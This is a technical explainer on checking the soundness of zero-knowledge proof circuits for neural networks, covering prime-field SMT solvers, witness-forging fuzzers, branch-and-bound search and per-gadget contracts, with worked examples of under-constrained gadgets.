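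Suppose that xy = 6 and x + y = 5, modulo 101, and Yices starts with x = 1. The first equation then requires y = 6 and the second y = 4. If Yices learned only that x isn't 1, it might need a hundred such conflicts to finish, or 2²⁵⁵ in a realistic field. It needs an explanation that rules out more than the value that failed. Eliminating y from the two equations gives x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose only solutions are x = 2 and x = 3, so this one conflict rules out the other 99 values.

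Hader, Kaufmann and Kovács (2023), in *SMT Solving over Finite Field Arithmetic*, showed how to construct such explanations in general and proved that finitely many are always enough. The search therefore always ends, so this method is also complete in principle.

Hader and colleagues tested Yices against cvc5 1.1.1 in 2024, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. The first test set contained 325 systems over small fields, with primes up to 211, and Yices tended to be faster on the systems built from simple factors. The second set was the 1,602 compiler queries that Ozdemir and colleagues had published. Many of these needed little algebra, and both solvers finished them immediately. On the rest, most of which used very large primes, cvc5 was better at proving unsatisfiability. Hader and colleagues attributed this to the size of the search space, where an explanation helps only if it excludes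 an enormous number of values.

### Six modules in order of cost

The newest of these solvers, ffsol from 2026, treats the Gröbner basis as a last resort. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* describes six modules, which it calls roughly in order of cost:

| Module | What it does | Example modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Equates variables that are the same polynomial of equal inputs | t = x², t′ = x′² and x = x′ give t = t′ |
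| Field-linear | Solves linear equations, treating each product as a new variable | x ≠ y², y² = yz and yz = x conflict, whatever y² and yz stand for |
| Integer-linear | Passes equations that cannot wrap around to an integer solver | The rescaling gadget, below |
| Clause inference | Splits products into alternatives | xy + x = 0 gives x = 0 or y = −1 |
| Gröbner basis | Looks for a certificate | The three polynomials f₁, f₂ and f₃ |
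| Real-number | Finds a real solution and converts it to the field | 2x = 7 has the solution 7/2, which becomes 54 |

As soon as a module finds a conflict or a new fact, control returns to the search engine. ffsol also runs its quick checks while the engine is still choosing among alternatives, whereas cvc5's field solvers run only after the engine has made all its choices. ffsol's last two modules also run only at that stage.

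The equivalence module suits determinism queries, which contain two copies of a circuit with the same inputs. Wherever the circuit computes a value directly from earlier ones, the module can equate the two copies of that value, then do the same for the next value. It can't do this for the quotient in the rescaling gadget, because v = 8q + r doesn't express q as a polynomial in v.

The integer-linear module can deal with that gadget. Assume that the circuit writes its range checks as products, r(r − 1)…(r − 7) = 0 and q(q − 1)…(q − 11) = 0. The module then reasons as follows:

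1. The products show that r lies between 0 and 7 and q between 0 and 11, and every field element, including v, lies between 0 and 100.
2. So v − 8q − r lies between −95 and 100. The only multiple of 101 in that interval is 0, so the equation holds over the ordinary integers as well.
3. The same is true of the second copy. Subtracting one from the other gives 8(q₁ − q₂) = r₂ − r₁.
4. If the quotients differ, the left side is at least 8 in size, while the right side is at most 7. That is a contradiction, so the gadget is deterministic.

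With a thirteenth quotient, the lower end in step 2 drops to −103. The equation could now wrap around, so the module sets it aside. This is correct because the gadget with thirteen quotients isn't deterministic.

The solver ffsol has no fallback that tries every value, so it returns "unknown" when all six of its modules have run without a result. By the rules given in the paper, this should happen with x² = 2 modulo 101, because the polynomial does not factor, its Gröbner basis contains no constant, and the real solution √2 has no counterpart in the field. cvc5's root-finding step decides the same equation immediately.

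### How the solvers compare now

The same paper compares ffsol with cvc5 1.2.2 and Yices 2.7.0 on two sets of queries, with a time limit of 300 seconds per query. The first set is again the 1,602 compiler queries, and the second is 719 determinism queries about circomlib gadgets.

| | ffsol | cvc5 | Yices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler queries: satisfiable | 811 | 789 | 802 |
| Compiler queries: unsatisfiable | 669 | 552 | 262 |
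| Compiler queries: undecided | 122 | 261 | 538 |
| circomlib queries: satisfiable | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| circomlib queries: unsatisfiable | 709 | 660 | 390 |
| circomlib queries: undecided | 7 | 55 | 324 |

The incomplete solver decided the most queries in both sets, 92% and 99%. Its lead is largest in the "unsatisfiable" rows, which matter most to an auditor trying to prove gadgets safe. The comparison has no separate column for cvc5's split solver, which had greatly improved results on determinism queries, so the gap on the circomlib set may depend on cvc5's settings.

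Yices is good at finding solutions but weak at proving that none exist. It was the only solver to identify all five satisfiable circomlib queries, and it found 59 solutions in the compiler set that ffsol missed. The satisfiable circomlib queries aren't necessarily bugs. cvc5 also decided 42 compiler queries that ffsol couldn't. These results support the advice in *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* to run several methods at once.

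An older approach did nearly as well as ffsol on the circomlib set. A tool called CIVER uses hand-made rules to rewrite determinism queries as integer problems without modular arithmetic, and z3 decided 98.2% of the rewritten queries. Integer encodings had performed poorly in 2023, but CIVER's rewriting gave z3 a much easier problem than the other solvers received. ffsol builds similar rules into its search, so an engineer doesn't have to apply them beforehand.

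ffsol's modules contribute very unequally. With only its Gröbner-basis module, ffsol proved 212 compiler queries unsatisfiable and found no solutions. Adding the field-linear module raised these counts to 411 unsatisfiable verdicts and 341 solutions. The real-number module, added last, raised the number of solutions from 444 to 811. The integer-linear module reduced the number of unsatisfiable verdicts on the compiler set from 576 to 570, but raised it from 696 to 705 on the circomlib set, where range checks are more common. The full solver called the Gröbner-basis module on only 2% of the unsatisfiable compiler queries.

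None of these queries comes from a neural-network circuit, so the percentages don't indicate how many of a model's gadgets a solver would reach a verdict on.

### Two ways of not answering

ffsol is incomplete by design. When it returns "unknown", it has tried all its methods, and running it longer would not change the result. The auditor should try a different solver or rewrite the query.

cvc5 and Yices are complete but can be too slow. A timeout might mean that the verdict was a minute away, or that the solver was working through 2²⁵⁵ values. From the outside, these look the same. A longer limit is worth trying once, and after that a smaller gadget is usually a better bet.

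Some procedures are incomplete because they only look for contradictions. *Integer Reasoning Modulo Different Constants in SMT* (Pertseva, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025) presents one for queries that involve more than one modulus. For example, a circuit over the field with 101 elements can multiply x and y modulo 7 by using the equation xy = 7k + r, with x, y and r between 0 and 6 and k between 0 and 5. The specification is that xy equals r modulo 7, which a prime-field solver can't express because each of its variables belongs to a single field.

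The procedure first establishes that both sides are at most 41, so the equation holds over the integers. It then reduces the equation modulo 7, which removes 7k and leaves the specification. The paper's motivating example, taken from library code by the company Succinct Labs, follows the same pattern with a 32-bit and a 256-bit prime. A person can prove it in a few lines, but cvc5, z3, MathSAT and Yices all failed to prove it within 20 minutes using an integer encoding.

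### Why "unsatisfiable" still counts

The parts of the problem that these solvers ignore are all restrictions on the solution, so ignoring them can make a solver miss a contradiction but can't create one. Without xᵖ − x, the Gröbner basis covers solutions in larger fields as well as those in the prime field. When the field-linear module treats y² as a new variable, it allows values of y² that no y could produce. In each case, the solver searches a larger set than it needs to, and if that set is empty, the original problem has no solution.

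A timeout also cannot cause a false "unsatisfiable" verdict, because the solver returns that verdict only after deriving a contradiction or eliminating every alternative.

The steps that add facts do need care. Moving an equation from the field to the integers is valid only if the equation can't wrap around, and the bit rule is valid only for lists that are short enough. A bug in such a step could produce a false "unsatisfiable", and the fault that TBTL reported in cvc5's split solver shows that false verdicts happen in practice. ffsol works quite differently from cvc5 and Yices but never contradicted either of them on the 2,321 queries, which is mildly reassuring.

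A certificate would be better evidence, because nobody would have to trust the solver that found it. For a query with alternatives, one identity isn't enough. The small query with z and w needs one for each branch:

- For z = 0: 1 = w·z − (zw − 1)
- For z = 4: 1 = 76t·((zw − 1) − w(z − 4)) − (t(w − 76) − 1)

Here t is the extra variable that expresses w ≠ 76, and the second identity holds modulo 101, where 4 · 76 = 1. A reader can confirm the verdict by hand from these two identities and the fact that z can take no other values.

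Larger queries need many more branches, and the multipliers can be far longer than the original equations, so checking has to be automatic. *Recycling Algebraic Proof Certificates* (2025) cites three programs that check algebraic proofs: Pacheck, Pastèque and Nuss-Checker. A solver would have to record its reasoning in a form that one of these checkers accepts, including the steps that aren't algebra over the field, such as the move to integers. For equations such as x² = 2, the certificate would also have to involve xᵖ − x, which is too large to write out, so the checker would need a rule for finding roots.

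ffsol does not produce certificates for its "unsatisfiable" verdicts yet. Its Gröbner-basis module can obtain one from the algebra program it calls, but that module takes part in so few of the verdicts that this helps little. Its developers list proof generation as future work, and consider it all the more necessary because ffsol depends on outside programs for its Gröbner bases. In the meantime, an "unsatisfiable" from ffsol rests on the correctness of ffsol, of z3, which handles its integer and real arithmetic, and occasionally of a computer algebra system.

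## How far automatic checking reaches on neural-network circuits

The published benchmarks for prime-field solvers come from compilers and general-purpose gadgets, so they don't show how an exact solver performs on neural-network circuits. One experiment by Xue and colleagues does. They used cvc5 to look for redundant constraints in model circuits, checking whether each constraint was entailed by all the others together. They wanted an exact result to compare with their own static analysis, which is much faster but can miss redundant constraints.

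The test circuits came from five kinds of neural network, shrunk until they had between 116 and about 7,200 constraints. The SMT solver cvc5 had 24 hours for each circuit and finished only the smallest, a simple network with 116 constraints. It took 11.4 hours to find the redundant constraints in that circuit. The static analysis found the same constraints in 0.06 seconds.

The exact run averaged about six minutes per constraint. At that rate, checking the study's largest full-size circuit, which has 25.3 million constraints, would take about 280 years. It would probably take much longer, because each query includes all the rest of the circuit, so larger circuits produce larger queries.

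### What the experiment leaves open

Xue and colleagues used an integer encoding, which tends to be slow for field arithmetic, rather than cvc5's field solvers. So 116 constraints is not necessarily the limit for SMT solvers.

They also tested every constraint for redundancy, which is not the question an auditor would ask. This takes many queries, and all of them had to fit within the 24 hours, so cvc5 may have decided some queries on the four unfinished circuits before time ran out. For each necessary constraint, the solver also has to construct a witness for the entire rest of the circuit.

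An auditor could instead pose a single determinism query, which a solver can sometimes prove unsatisfiable layer by layer. Nobody has reported whether this works on a network with 7,200 constraints.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a run of a native field solver on a neural-network circuit. Xue and colleagues have released their model generators, code and results, so someone could repeat their experiment with a field solver. For now, the 11.4-hour run is the only direct measurement, and the best current solvers could probably do better.

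### The size of real circuits

Even a large improvement would leave a wide gap. These are some of the full circuits from the same study, before any constraints were removed:

| Network | Task | Constraints in zkml | Constraints in ezkl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MLP | Recognising digits | 6,300 | 416,500 |
| LeNet-5 | Recognising digits | 338,100 | 2.2 million |
| BERT-tiny | Processing text | 57,200 | 10.2 million |
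| PTB-LSTM | Predicting words | 76,100 | 16.2 million |
| MobileNet-v2 | Classifying photographs | Not supported | 25.3 million |

The zkml versions of the two text networks are smaller models, because proving the full models would have needed more than the server's 768 gigabytes of memory. For the simplest digit network, the ezkl circuit has 66 times as many constraints as the zkml one, so the choice of framework can affect the number of constraints as much as the choice of model does.

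All of these networks are tiny by current standards. *Bionetta* (2025), a paper on a rival proving framework, estimates that circuits in ezkl and zkml grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For language models, the length of the text matters too. Solberg puts the record for one 16,384-token Sable proof at about 6 · 10¹¹ committed field elements. That is more than 20,000 elements for every constraint in the MobileNet circuit, though the comparison is rough because the elements are values rather than constraints. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, so a solver could not load a query that named each one separately.

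No foreseeable solver will check such a computation in one query. But most of it is the same few gadgets repeated billions of times, so an engineer can check each kind of gadget once, provided the results can be combined.

### How many real bugs the tools find

Tools for Circom circuits work on smaller pieces of code, and their results show how solvers perform on real bugs. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six of these tools on their collection of 70 bugs, first with the faulty code isolated in a small wrapper and then in the original project. They could test only 56 of the bugs in the original project, because the other projects no longer compiled. Each run was limited to ten minutes on a machine with eight virtual processors.

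At least one tool found 32 of the 70 bugs in isolated code (46%) and 11 of the 56 in whole projects (20%). The results depended heavily on the cause:

| Root cause | Found in isolated code | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
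| Faulty circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

(The paper's text gives 20% for assigned but unconstrained values in whole projects, but only the 2 of 5 in its table fits the total of 11.)

The drop from 46% to 20% exaggerates the effect of project size because the two percentages cover different sets of bugs. The paper's figures imply that, of the 56 bugs tested both ways, the tools found 20 in isolated code and 11 in whole projects. Five of those 11 went undetected in isolated code, so testing a gadget alone can also miss bugs that testing the whole project finds.

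Most of the timeouts came from SMT queries. CIVER, which rewrites determinism queries for z3, found 20 bugs in isolated code but crashed or failed on 26 and ran out of time on 14. Circomspect, which looks for suspicious patterns in the source code, never timed out but found only one bug. Better field solvers should help with the timeouts, but they won't reveal that a benchmark circuit leaves out the dataset commitment, because such a circuit can still be deterministic.

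These rates are a rough guide at best for model circuits. An auditor could allow far more than ten minutes and write a specification for each gadget, which Kolozyan and colleagues deliberately did not do. But model circuits are much larger than most circuits these tools can handle. Picus, one of the better-known determinism checkers, handles only thousands of constraints, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026).

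### After a timeout, try to forge a witness

When a solver can't reach a result on a gadget, the auditor can look for a bad witness by other means, such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated tests. Ordinary fuzzing varies only the inputs, which reveals crashes and wrong answers but almost never a missing constraint, because the unmodified software still computes the right values and the circuit accepts them. To find missing constraints, the fuzzer has to tamper with the witness as a dishonest prover would.

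*zkFuzz* (2025) searches for bugs by altering both the program that computes the witness and that program's inputs. If the altered program produces a wrong output and the constraints still accept it, the circuit has a bug. On 452 real Circom circuits, this method found 30% to 300% more bugs than four earlier tools, with no false alarms. Eleven of the bugs were in zk-regex, a library for proving that a text matches a pattern, and earned bounties.

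In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested the compilers and libraries that produce circuits. Their tool runs a program honestly on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the two witnesses, taking the input from the first run, the output from the second, and a mix of the values in between. A sound circuit must reject the combined witness, because that input never produces that output.

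One bug found this way was in Noir's elliptic-curve library. A function returns the two coordinates of a point and a flag that is true only for the "point at infinity", the curve's equivalent of zero. The test program returned 123 if the flag was true and 42 otherwise. An honest run on input 1 gave an ordinary point and 42, and a run on input 0 gave the point at infinity and 123. The tool combined the input and coordinates from the first run with the flag and output from the second. The circuit accepted this combination because no constraint connected the flag to the coordinates.

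The tool found 13 bugs in four toolchains (Circom, Corset, Gnark and Noir). Seven of them could make a circuit accept a false result, and one of those seven, in Noir, earned a $70,000 bounty. Given the same time, an older fuzzer that checks only honest runs found none of the bugs that the forged witnesses had revealed.

Mixing honest witnesses can't expose a missing range check with fixed limits, a limitation that matters for neural networks. Every value in the mixture is already within its proper range, so the missing check would not have rejected it. For example, the rescaling gadget v = 8q + r with p = 101 might lack a range check on q. Honest runs on 45 and 53 give (q, r) = (5, 5) and (6, 5). If the fuzzer combines v = 45 with q = 6 and r = 5, the equation fails, because 8 · 6 + 5 is 53. A forgery for v = 45, such as (43, 4), needs a quotient that no honest run contains.

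### Aiming at the weak points

A fuzzer can do better if it targets the places where faults are likely. Wen and colleagues tested zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), whose circuits encode a processor, so that one circuit can prove the execution of any program. They listed 60 corner cases such a circuit must handle, such as division by zero or a number that crosses a byte boundary. Their tool generates programs that reach these cases and alters the witness at that point.

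For example, a processor instruction can contain a 12-bit constant, which the OpenVM circuit split into two bytes. The upper byte should hold only four bits, but the circuit didn't check this. When the tool changed that byte from 15 to 31, the constraints accepted 8,191 as the constant instead of 4,095, which represents −1 in 12 bits.

On a benchmark of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, this approach found 25, while the best earlier fuzzer found five. A version that altered values blindly found none of the 28 bugs that involved missing constraints. The tool also found 14 new bugs, all of which the developers have since fixed. Its quick check covers only nearby constraints and skips lookups between tables, so the tool confirms each missing constraint by generating a full proof and giving it to the unmodified verifier.

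Of the 12 known bugs that the tool missed, five required changing several values together. Forging a quotient in the rescaling gadget would also require this, because the quotient q and remainder r must change together. In a 254-bit field, guessing both at random would almost never succeed, but a fuzzer that picks a wrong remainder between 0 and 7 and solves the equation for q succeeds on the first attempt. An auditor of a model circuit could write a similar rule for each gadget and add corner cases such as remainders at their limit, tied argmax scores and accumulators close to the prime.

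### Searching by intervals

Fuzzing tries one witness at a time, whereas branch-and-bound search can rule out whole ranges of values at once. It works like this for v = 45 in the gadget without a range check on q:

1. Start with q anywhere from 0 to 100 and r from 0 to 7. The expression 8q + r − 45 then lies between −45 and 762. That interval contains several multiples of 101, so solutions are possible.
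2. Split the range of q into smaller parts and repeat the calculation for each.
3. For q from 6 to 17, the expression lies between 3 and 98. There is no multiple of 101 in that interval, so the search discards all 12 quotients together.
4. For q = 5, the interval runs from −5 to 2 and contains 0, which gives the honest remainder, 5.
5. For q = 18, it runs from 99 to 106 and contains 101, which gives a second solution with r = 2. The gadget is under-constrained.

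If the circuit limited q to between 0 and 11, the search would discard 0 to 4 and 6 to 11 and find only the honest witness. This would prove that witness unique for v = 45, because the search would have ruled out every other possibility.

Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, built a search of this kind called ZEBRA and ran it on five zkVMs. They tested each of 127 processor instructions on single random inputs, with a limit of 100 seconds. ZEBRA verified 61 instructions (48%), and the SMT solver z3, using bit-vectors, verified 40 (31%). On the 31 that both verified, ZEBRA was about 50 times faster on average. ZEBRA generally failed on division, but z3 verified one division table that ZEBRA could not, so the two methods complement each other.

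ZEBRA can also check a range of inputs by counting solutions. A count would reveal the error in the rescaling gadget with thirteen permitted quotients, which has 104 pairs of quotient and remainder for 101 values of v. A correct total is less conclusive, because an input with two witnesses can cancel out an input with none. The largest ranges tested covered 16,384 combinations of inputs, while two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations.

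To find bugs, Takahashi and colleagues started the search near an honest witness and let only some of its values vary. This revealed 11 previously unknown bugs, one of which let a prover obtain a valid proof for any program without running it. Four of the 11 affect only malformed programs. A fuzzer found none of the bugs in six hours per zkVM. It could tamper only with the simulated execution, and the software that filled in the rest of the witness then set the remaining values to match.

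The method may not transfer well to neural networks. It depends on each constraint having few variables, which keeps the intervals narrow. A layer's weighted sum can involve thousands of values, so its interval could be too wide to exclude anything. Rescalings, comparisons and activation functions look more promising, except for the division by a variable denominator in softmax. Neither Takahashi and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested circuits produced by ezkl or zkml.

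### What a clean run is worth

An accepted forgery settles the matter, because anyone can check it. Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. Watzinger and colleagues measured this by running their tool again on toolchain versions with known bugs, ten times for a week each. There were five bugs that forged witnesses had originally exposed and that the developers had since fixed:

| Bug | Runs that found it again | Median time when found |
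|---|---|---|
| Noir: large constraints translated wrongly | 10 of 10 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| Gnark: unconstrained values in a curve operation | 10 of 10 | 4 hours 9 minutes |
| Noir: flag for the point at infinity | 9 of 10 | 3 days 1 hour |
| Corset: constraints missing after a return statement | 1 of 10 | 6 days 13 hours |
| Circom: wrong sign in a translation step | 0 of 10 | Not found |

A team that tested Corset for a week and found nothing would have learned very little about whether the fourth bug was present, because nine out of ten runs did not detect it.

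Even a very large number of tests can miss an unsafe deletion if each test changes only one value. Xue and colleagues tested their reduced circuits with 362 billion forged witnesses, each with one value changed, and the circuits rejected them all. Suppose someone had wrongly deleted the range check on q from the rescaling gadget. A test might change q from 5 to 43 and leave r at 5, which gives 8 · 43 + 5 = 349 ≡ 46 (mod 101). Since v is 45, the equation rejects the forgery, and the deletion looks safe. Changing r to 4 as well would have exposed the error, because 8 · 43 + 4 = 348 ≡ 45 (mod 101). Xue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely on a proof for the soundness of their deletions. They used the tests to catch programming errors in the tool.

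Auditors can learn more from a fuzzing run that finds no bugs if they also break the circuit on purpose. In a test on a small two-layer model, Solberg forged a normalization step so that its arithmetic wrapped around, and Sable's verifier rejected the proof. When Solberg removed the relevant bound from the prover and verifier, the verifier accepted the same proof. The bound is therefore necessary, and the test can detect its removal. An auditor who repeats this for every range check in a gadget learns which omissions the fuzzer would catch, although the fuzzer may still miss faults that nobody planted.

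A completed branch-and-bound search is stronger evidence because it covers every witness within its limits. For ZEBRA, those limits are the chosen inputs and the assumption that all the other tables are correct. If the search runs out of time, the untested regions could contain a forgery, so the auditor should record the gadget as tested but unproved.

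## Checking each gadget once and combining the results

Sable's huge circuit consists of roughly a dozen kinds of gadget, repeated across layers, tokens and neurons. An engineer can check each kind once if the result applies everywhere the circuit uses that kind.

To make sure of that, the engineer gives each gadget a contract, which consists of an assumption about the gadget's inputs and a guarantee about its output. The work then has two parts:

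1. For each kind of gadget, ask a solver for a witness that meets the assumption and satisfies the constraints but violates the guarantee.
2. For each connection between gadgets, check that the guarantees on the incoming values imply the next gadget's assumption.

Checking the connections mostly means comparing intervals, so an ordinary program can check millions of them. The program must also confirm that the two connected gadgets use the same value, either as one variable or through a copy constraint. The Orchard circuit lacked such a link, and comparing intervals would not have revealed the omission. Someone also has to compare the wiring with the model's architecture, because a circuit that connected two layers in the wrong order could still pass every interval check.

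### A contract for rounding

Sable has a gadget that divides an accumulator by 2ᵏ and rounds to the nearest integer. Take the largest shift it allows, k = 24, which means dividing by 16,777,216. For an accumulator a and an output c, the circuit requires two things:

- a + 2²³ − 2²⁴ · c lies between 0 and 2²⁴ − 1
- c lies between −64 and 63

Adding 2²³, half the divisor, makes the gadget round to the nearest integer. The limits on c are there to prevent wrap-around. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433.

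A determinism query on this gadget alone is satisfiable. For a = 1,048,576,001, the circuit accepts both c = 63, with remainder 1, and c = −64, with remainder 0. The two outputs are 127 apart, and 127 · 2²⁴ is p − 1, so switching from one to the other changes the remainder by 1 modulo p. The circuit accepts the same two outputs for every accumulator from 1,048,576,001 to 1,065,353,215.

The gadget is still safe if the accumulator never gets that large. Solberg states the condition as |a| + 2³⁰ + 2²³ < p, which limits a to the interval from −1,048,576,000 to 1,048,576,000 and excludes every value with two outputs. If the query includes this condition, the solver should return "unsatisfiable", and c is then guaranteed to be a divided by 2²⁴, rounded to the nearest integer.

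The shift k is a constant in the query, so each value of k needs its own query. Sable's shifts range from −16 to 24, so 41 queries would cover this gadget throughout the model.

### Two layers and a length limit

Suppose a network has two layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and rounds the sum with the gadget above. Inputs and weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, so no product is larger than 16,129. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 products per neuron, the contracts fit together like this:

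| Step | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, layer 1 | Inputs and weights within ±127 | Accumulator within ±528,515,072, just under 2²⁹ |
| Rounding, layer 1 | Accumulator within ±1,048,576,000 | Correctly rounded output, within ±32 |
| Sum, layer 2 | Inputs and weights within ±127 | Accumulator within ±528,515,072 |
| Rounding, layer 2 | Accumulator within ±1,048,576,000 | Correctly rounded output, within ±32 |

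Each guarantee implies the assumption in the next row, so the network computes the right result for all inputs and weights in range. Adding more layers of the same kind would not require another solver query.

The prime p is nearly four times 2²⁹, so sums could be almost four times as long, up to 132,104 products, and still stay below p. But the rounding gadget needs room for its own arithmetic, so its assumption holds only up to about half that length. It always holds for a sum of 65,011 products but can fail for a sum of 65,012, whose total can reach 1,048,578,548.

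The circuit itself is unsound at that length. If all 65,012 inputs and weights are 127, the correct output is 63, the neuron's maximum, but the circuit also lets a prover claim −64, the minimum.

The longest 8-bit sum in Sable's models has 27,648 products, which is less than half the limit. A Qwen3 model that combines eight expert sub-networks in a single sum comes closer to its limit. That sum has only 6,144 products, but its inputs can reach 1,023, which lowers the limit to 8,070.

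Summing over all earlier tokens in attention would violate the contract. Each token can contribute up to 1,024 · 127 to a sum, so about 8,000 tokens could exceed the limit, and Sable handles 16,384. To avoid this, Solberg splits the sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens, rounds each block's sum and adds the rounded results.

### Assumptions that no gadget guarantees

The contracts in the table assume 8-bit weights, but no gadget in the network guarantees that. If the weights are public, anyone can check their range. For secret weights, Solberg suggests a separate range proof, which the company would need to produce only once per model release.

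Whether some assumptions hold depends on the data. Another of Sable's rounding gadgets caps its outputs at ±127 and is safe only up to a certain shift. The shift depends on the size of the numbers in the current row, which no one can know in advance, so the circuit range-checks the shift for every row.

A check like that can reject honest runs, so Solberg also adjusted the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, 134 of the 458,752 relevant weight columns could have caused too large a shift. The conversion program rounds those columns one or two bits more coarsely, and no honest run now fails the check.

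### Sable's two theorems

Solberg makes this kind of argument for every gadget in Sable and states the results as two theorems. The no-wrap theorem applies to each constraint when its variables lie in the ranges that the lookups enforce. If all the constraint's terms are moved to one side and evaluated over the integers, the result always has absolute value less than p. The constraint therefore holds in the field exactly when it holds over the integers. The bound on this absolute value is 2³⁰·⁹, about 6% below p, for all gadgets but one. For the gadget that caps its outputs, the bound depends on a constant of the layer.

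By the determinism theorem, each gadget accepts exactly one output for inputs in range, and that output is the one the integer model function gives. The theorem therefore covers functional correctness as well as determinism, and the gadgets together accept only correct runs of the whole model. Both theorems assume that the committed weights lie within ±127 and that the numbers representing the input tokens fit in 24 bits.

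These are proofs on paper, and a person writing one can overlook a bound. That nearly happened with Sable's rounding gadget, which also accepts negative shifts. These multiply the accumulator by a power of two. An early version did not limit the accumulator first, so the product could exceed p and wrap around to a number that looked valid. A randomised search during development constructed such cases, and Solberg added the missing bound.

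Reusing a gadget with larger inputs can also break it. One of Sable's gadgets chooses the smallest exponent e at which a row of numbers fits into 8 bits. To show that no smaller exponent works, the prover picks an element a from the row. If a is positive, the circuit checks that 4a − 255 · 2ᵉ is not negative. This check works while the numbers stay below 2²³, but accumulators can reach 2²⁹, where 4a can exceed p and e can be as large as 22.

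With e = 22 and a = 0, the expression is −1,069,547,520, which is 1,061,158,913 in the field. The check accepts anything below 2³⁰ as non-negative, so this value passes. A prover could then divide a row of small numbers by about four million, turning them all into zeros. For accumulators, Solberg divides the whole inequality by 4, which prevents the forgery. A contract limiting the inputs to 2²³ would have exposed the problem where the gadgets connect, even if nobody had thought of the attack.

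### Spreading uniqueness through a circuit

Software can do part of this work without contracts by keeping track of which values are uniquely determined. QED², the method behind the determinism checker Picus, combines simple rules for this with SMT queries, as Xue and colleagues describe. Take a small circuit over the field with 101 elements. Its inputs are x, y and w, and its constraints are v = x · y, v = 8q + r and z = q · w, with q from 0 to 11 and r from 0 to 7. The reasoning goes as follows:

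1. The inputs x, y and w are the same in both copies of the circuit, so mark them as unique.
2. Since v is the product of two unique values, mark v as unique too.
3. The equation v = 8q + r has two unknowns, so no simple rule applies. Ask a solver whether two witnesses can share v and differ in q. The result is "unsatisfiable", so mark q.
4. Now r = v − 8q and z = q · w are also unique, and z is the output.

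This process is called uniqueness propagation. The solver is needed only for the step that the simple rules cannot settle, and that query can be much smaller than one about the whole circuit. The simple rules take almost no time, so they can cover long stretches of ordinary arithmetic. Kolozyan and colleagues report that RISC Zero, which builds a zkVM, runs Picus in its automatic build process.

Knowing that a gadget's inputs are unique is not always enough to prove that its output is unique. In the two-layer network, the accumulator's uniqueness does not rule out the value 1,048,576,001, for which the rounding gadget accepts both 63 and −64. A query about that gadget alone would return "satisfiable", even though sums of 32,768 products can never reach such a value. To avoid this false alarm, the query must also include the bound on the accumulator, or enough of the earlier circuit to derive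 it. Like any determinism check, uniqueness propagation cannot detect a gadget whose output is unique but wrong.

### Writing the contracts down in CIVER

CIVER supports contracts more directly. Circom programmers build circuits from reusable pieces called templates, and CIVER lets them add preconditions and postconditions, which correspond to assumptions and guarantees. It can then check each template separately. When a larger template uses a smaller one, CIVER checks that the smaller template's preconditions hold and relies on the properties it has already established, so the solver doesn't process the smaller template's constraints again.

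Suppose a template compares two scores and works only if both fit in four bits. If this requirement is a precondition, CIVER can report every place where a circuit passes the template a score that isn't constrained to four bits. Kolozyan and colleagues note that CIVER detects missing range checks in this way. It could also help with unsafe reuse of circuits.

Their experiment did not test this ability because they ran every tool without manual annotations. It would be useful to know how many more bugs CIVER could find with preconditions, but someone would first have to write them for each template. A precondition for a comparison takes a minute to write, but one for softmax takes more thought because it has to bound the denominator and specify how the division rounds.

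### Checking a compiler's rules

Ozdemir and colleagues in effect gave contracts to the CirC compiler's rules for translating true-or-false values and fixed-width integers into field elements. They first define when a field element is a valid encoding. For example, 1 encodes "true" and 0 encodes "false". An integer can be encoded as a single field element or as a list of bits.

Every rule for an operation then has the same contract. If the inputs are valid encodings and the equations that the rule adds are satisfied, the output must be a valid encoding of the operation's result. For "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, a correct rule returns x + w − 2xw. The paper's worked example instead has 1 − x − w + 2xw, which is the formula for the opposite operation. A solver checking that rule against its contract would find the counterexample x = w = 0, where the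 formula gives 1 instead of 0.

Ozdemir and colleagues prove on paper that if all the rules satisfy their contracts, this part of the compiler translates every program correctly. The proof follows the compiler's steps in order. Variables and constants start with valid encodings, and each further rule preserves validity, so the whole program ends up with a valid encoding. Another theorem lets engineers verify each stage of a compiler separately and combine the results.

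The solver's part of the work was limited to four bits and four operands. Within those limits, cvc5 or an exhaustive search verified 618 of the 622 conditions, each in at most 30 minutes. The four left unverified were one addition of four 4-bit numbers and three multiplications of three or four numbers.

These small checks uncovered four bugs:

| Operation | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Field division x/y | The result should be 0 when y = 0, but the equation has no solution unless x is also 0 | Some honest runs have no proof |
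| Bit shifts | The circuit rejects shifts by the full width of the number or more | Some honest runs have no proof |
| Integer division by zero | The circuit accepts any result instead of the prescribed one | The prover can choose the result |
| Integer comparison | The circuit tests the prover's bits when it should enforce them | The prover can reverse a comparison |

The comparison bug matters most for neural networks, because the compiler used the same code for division and remainder. To decide whether 2 is at least 1, the circuit computed the difference, 1, and tested whether it fitted in four bits. The prover supplied the bits, and the circuit checked whether they added up to the difference. The correct bits, 0001, passed the test. But a dishonest prover could supply 0000, which added up to 0, so the test failed and the circuit concluded that 2 was less than 1.

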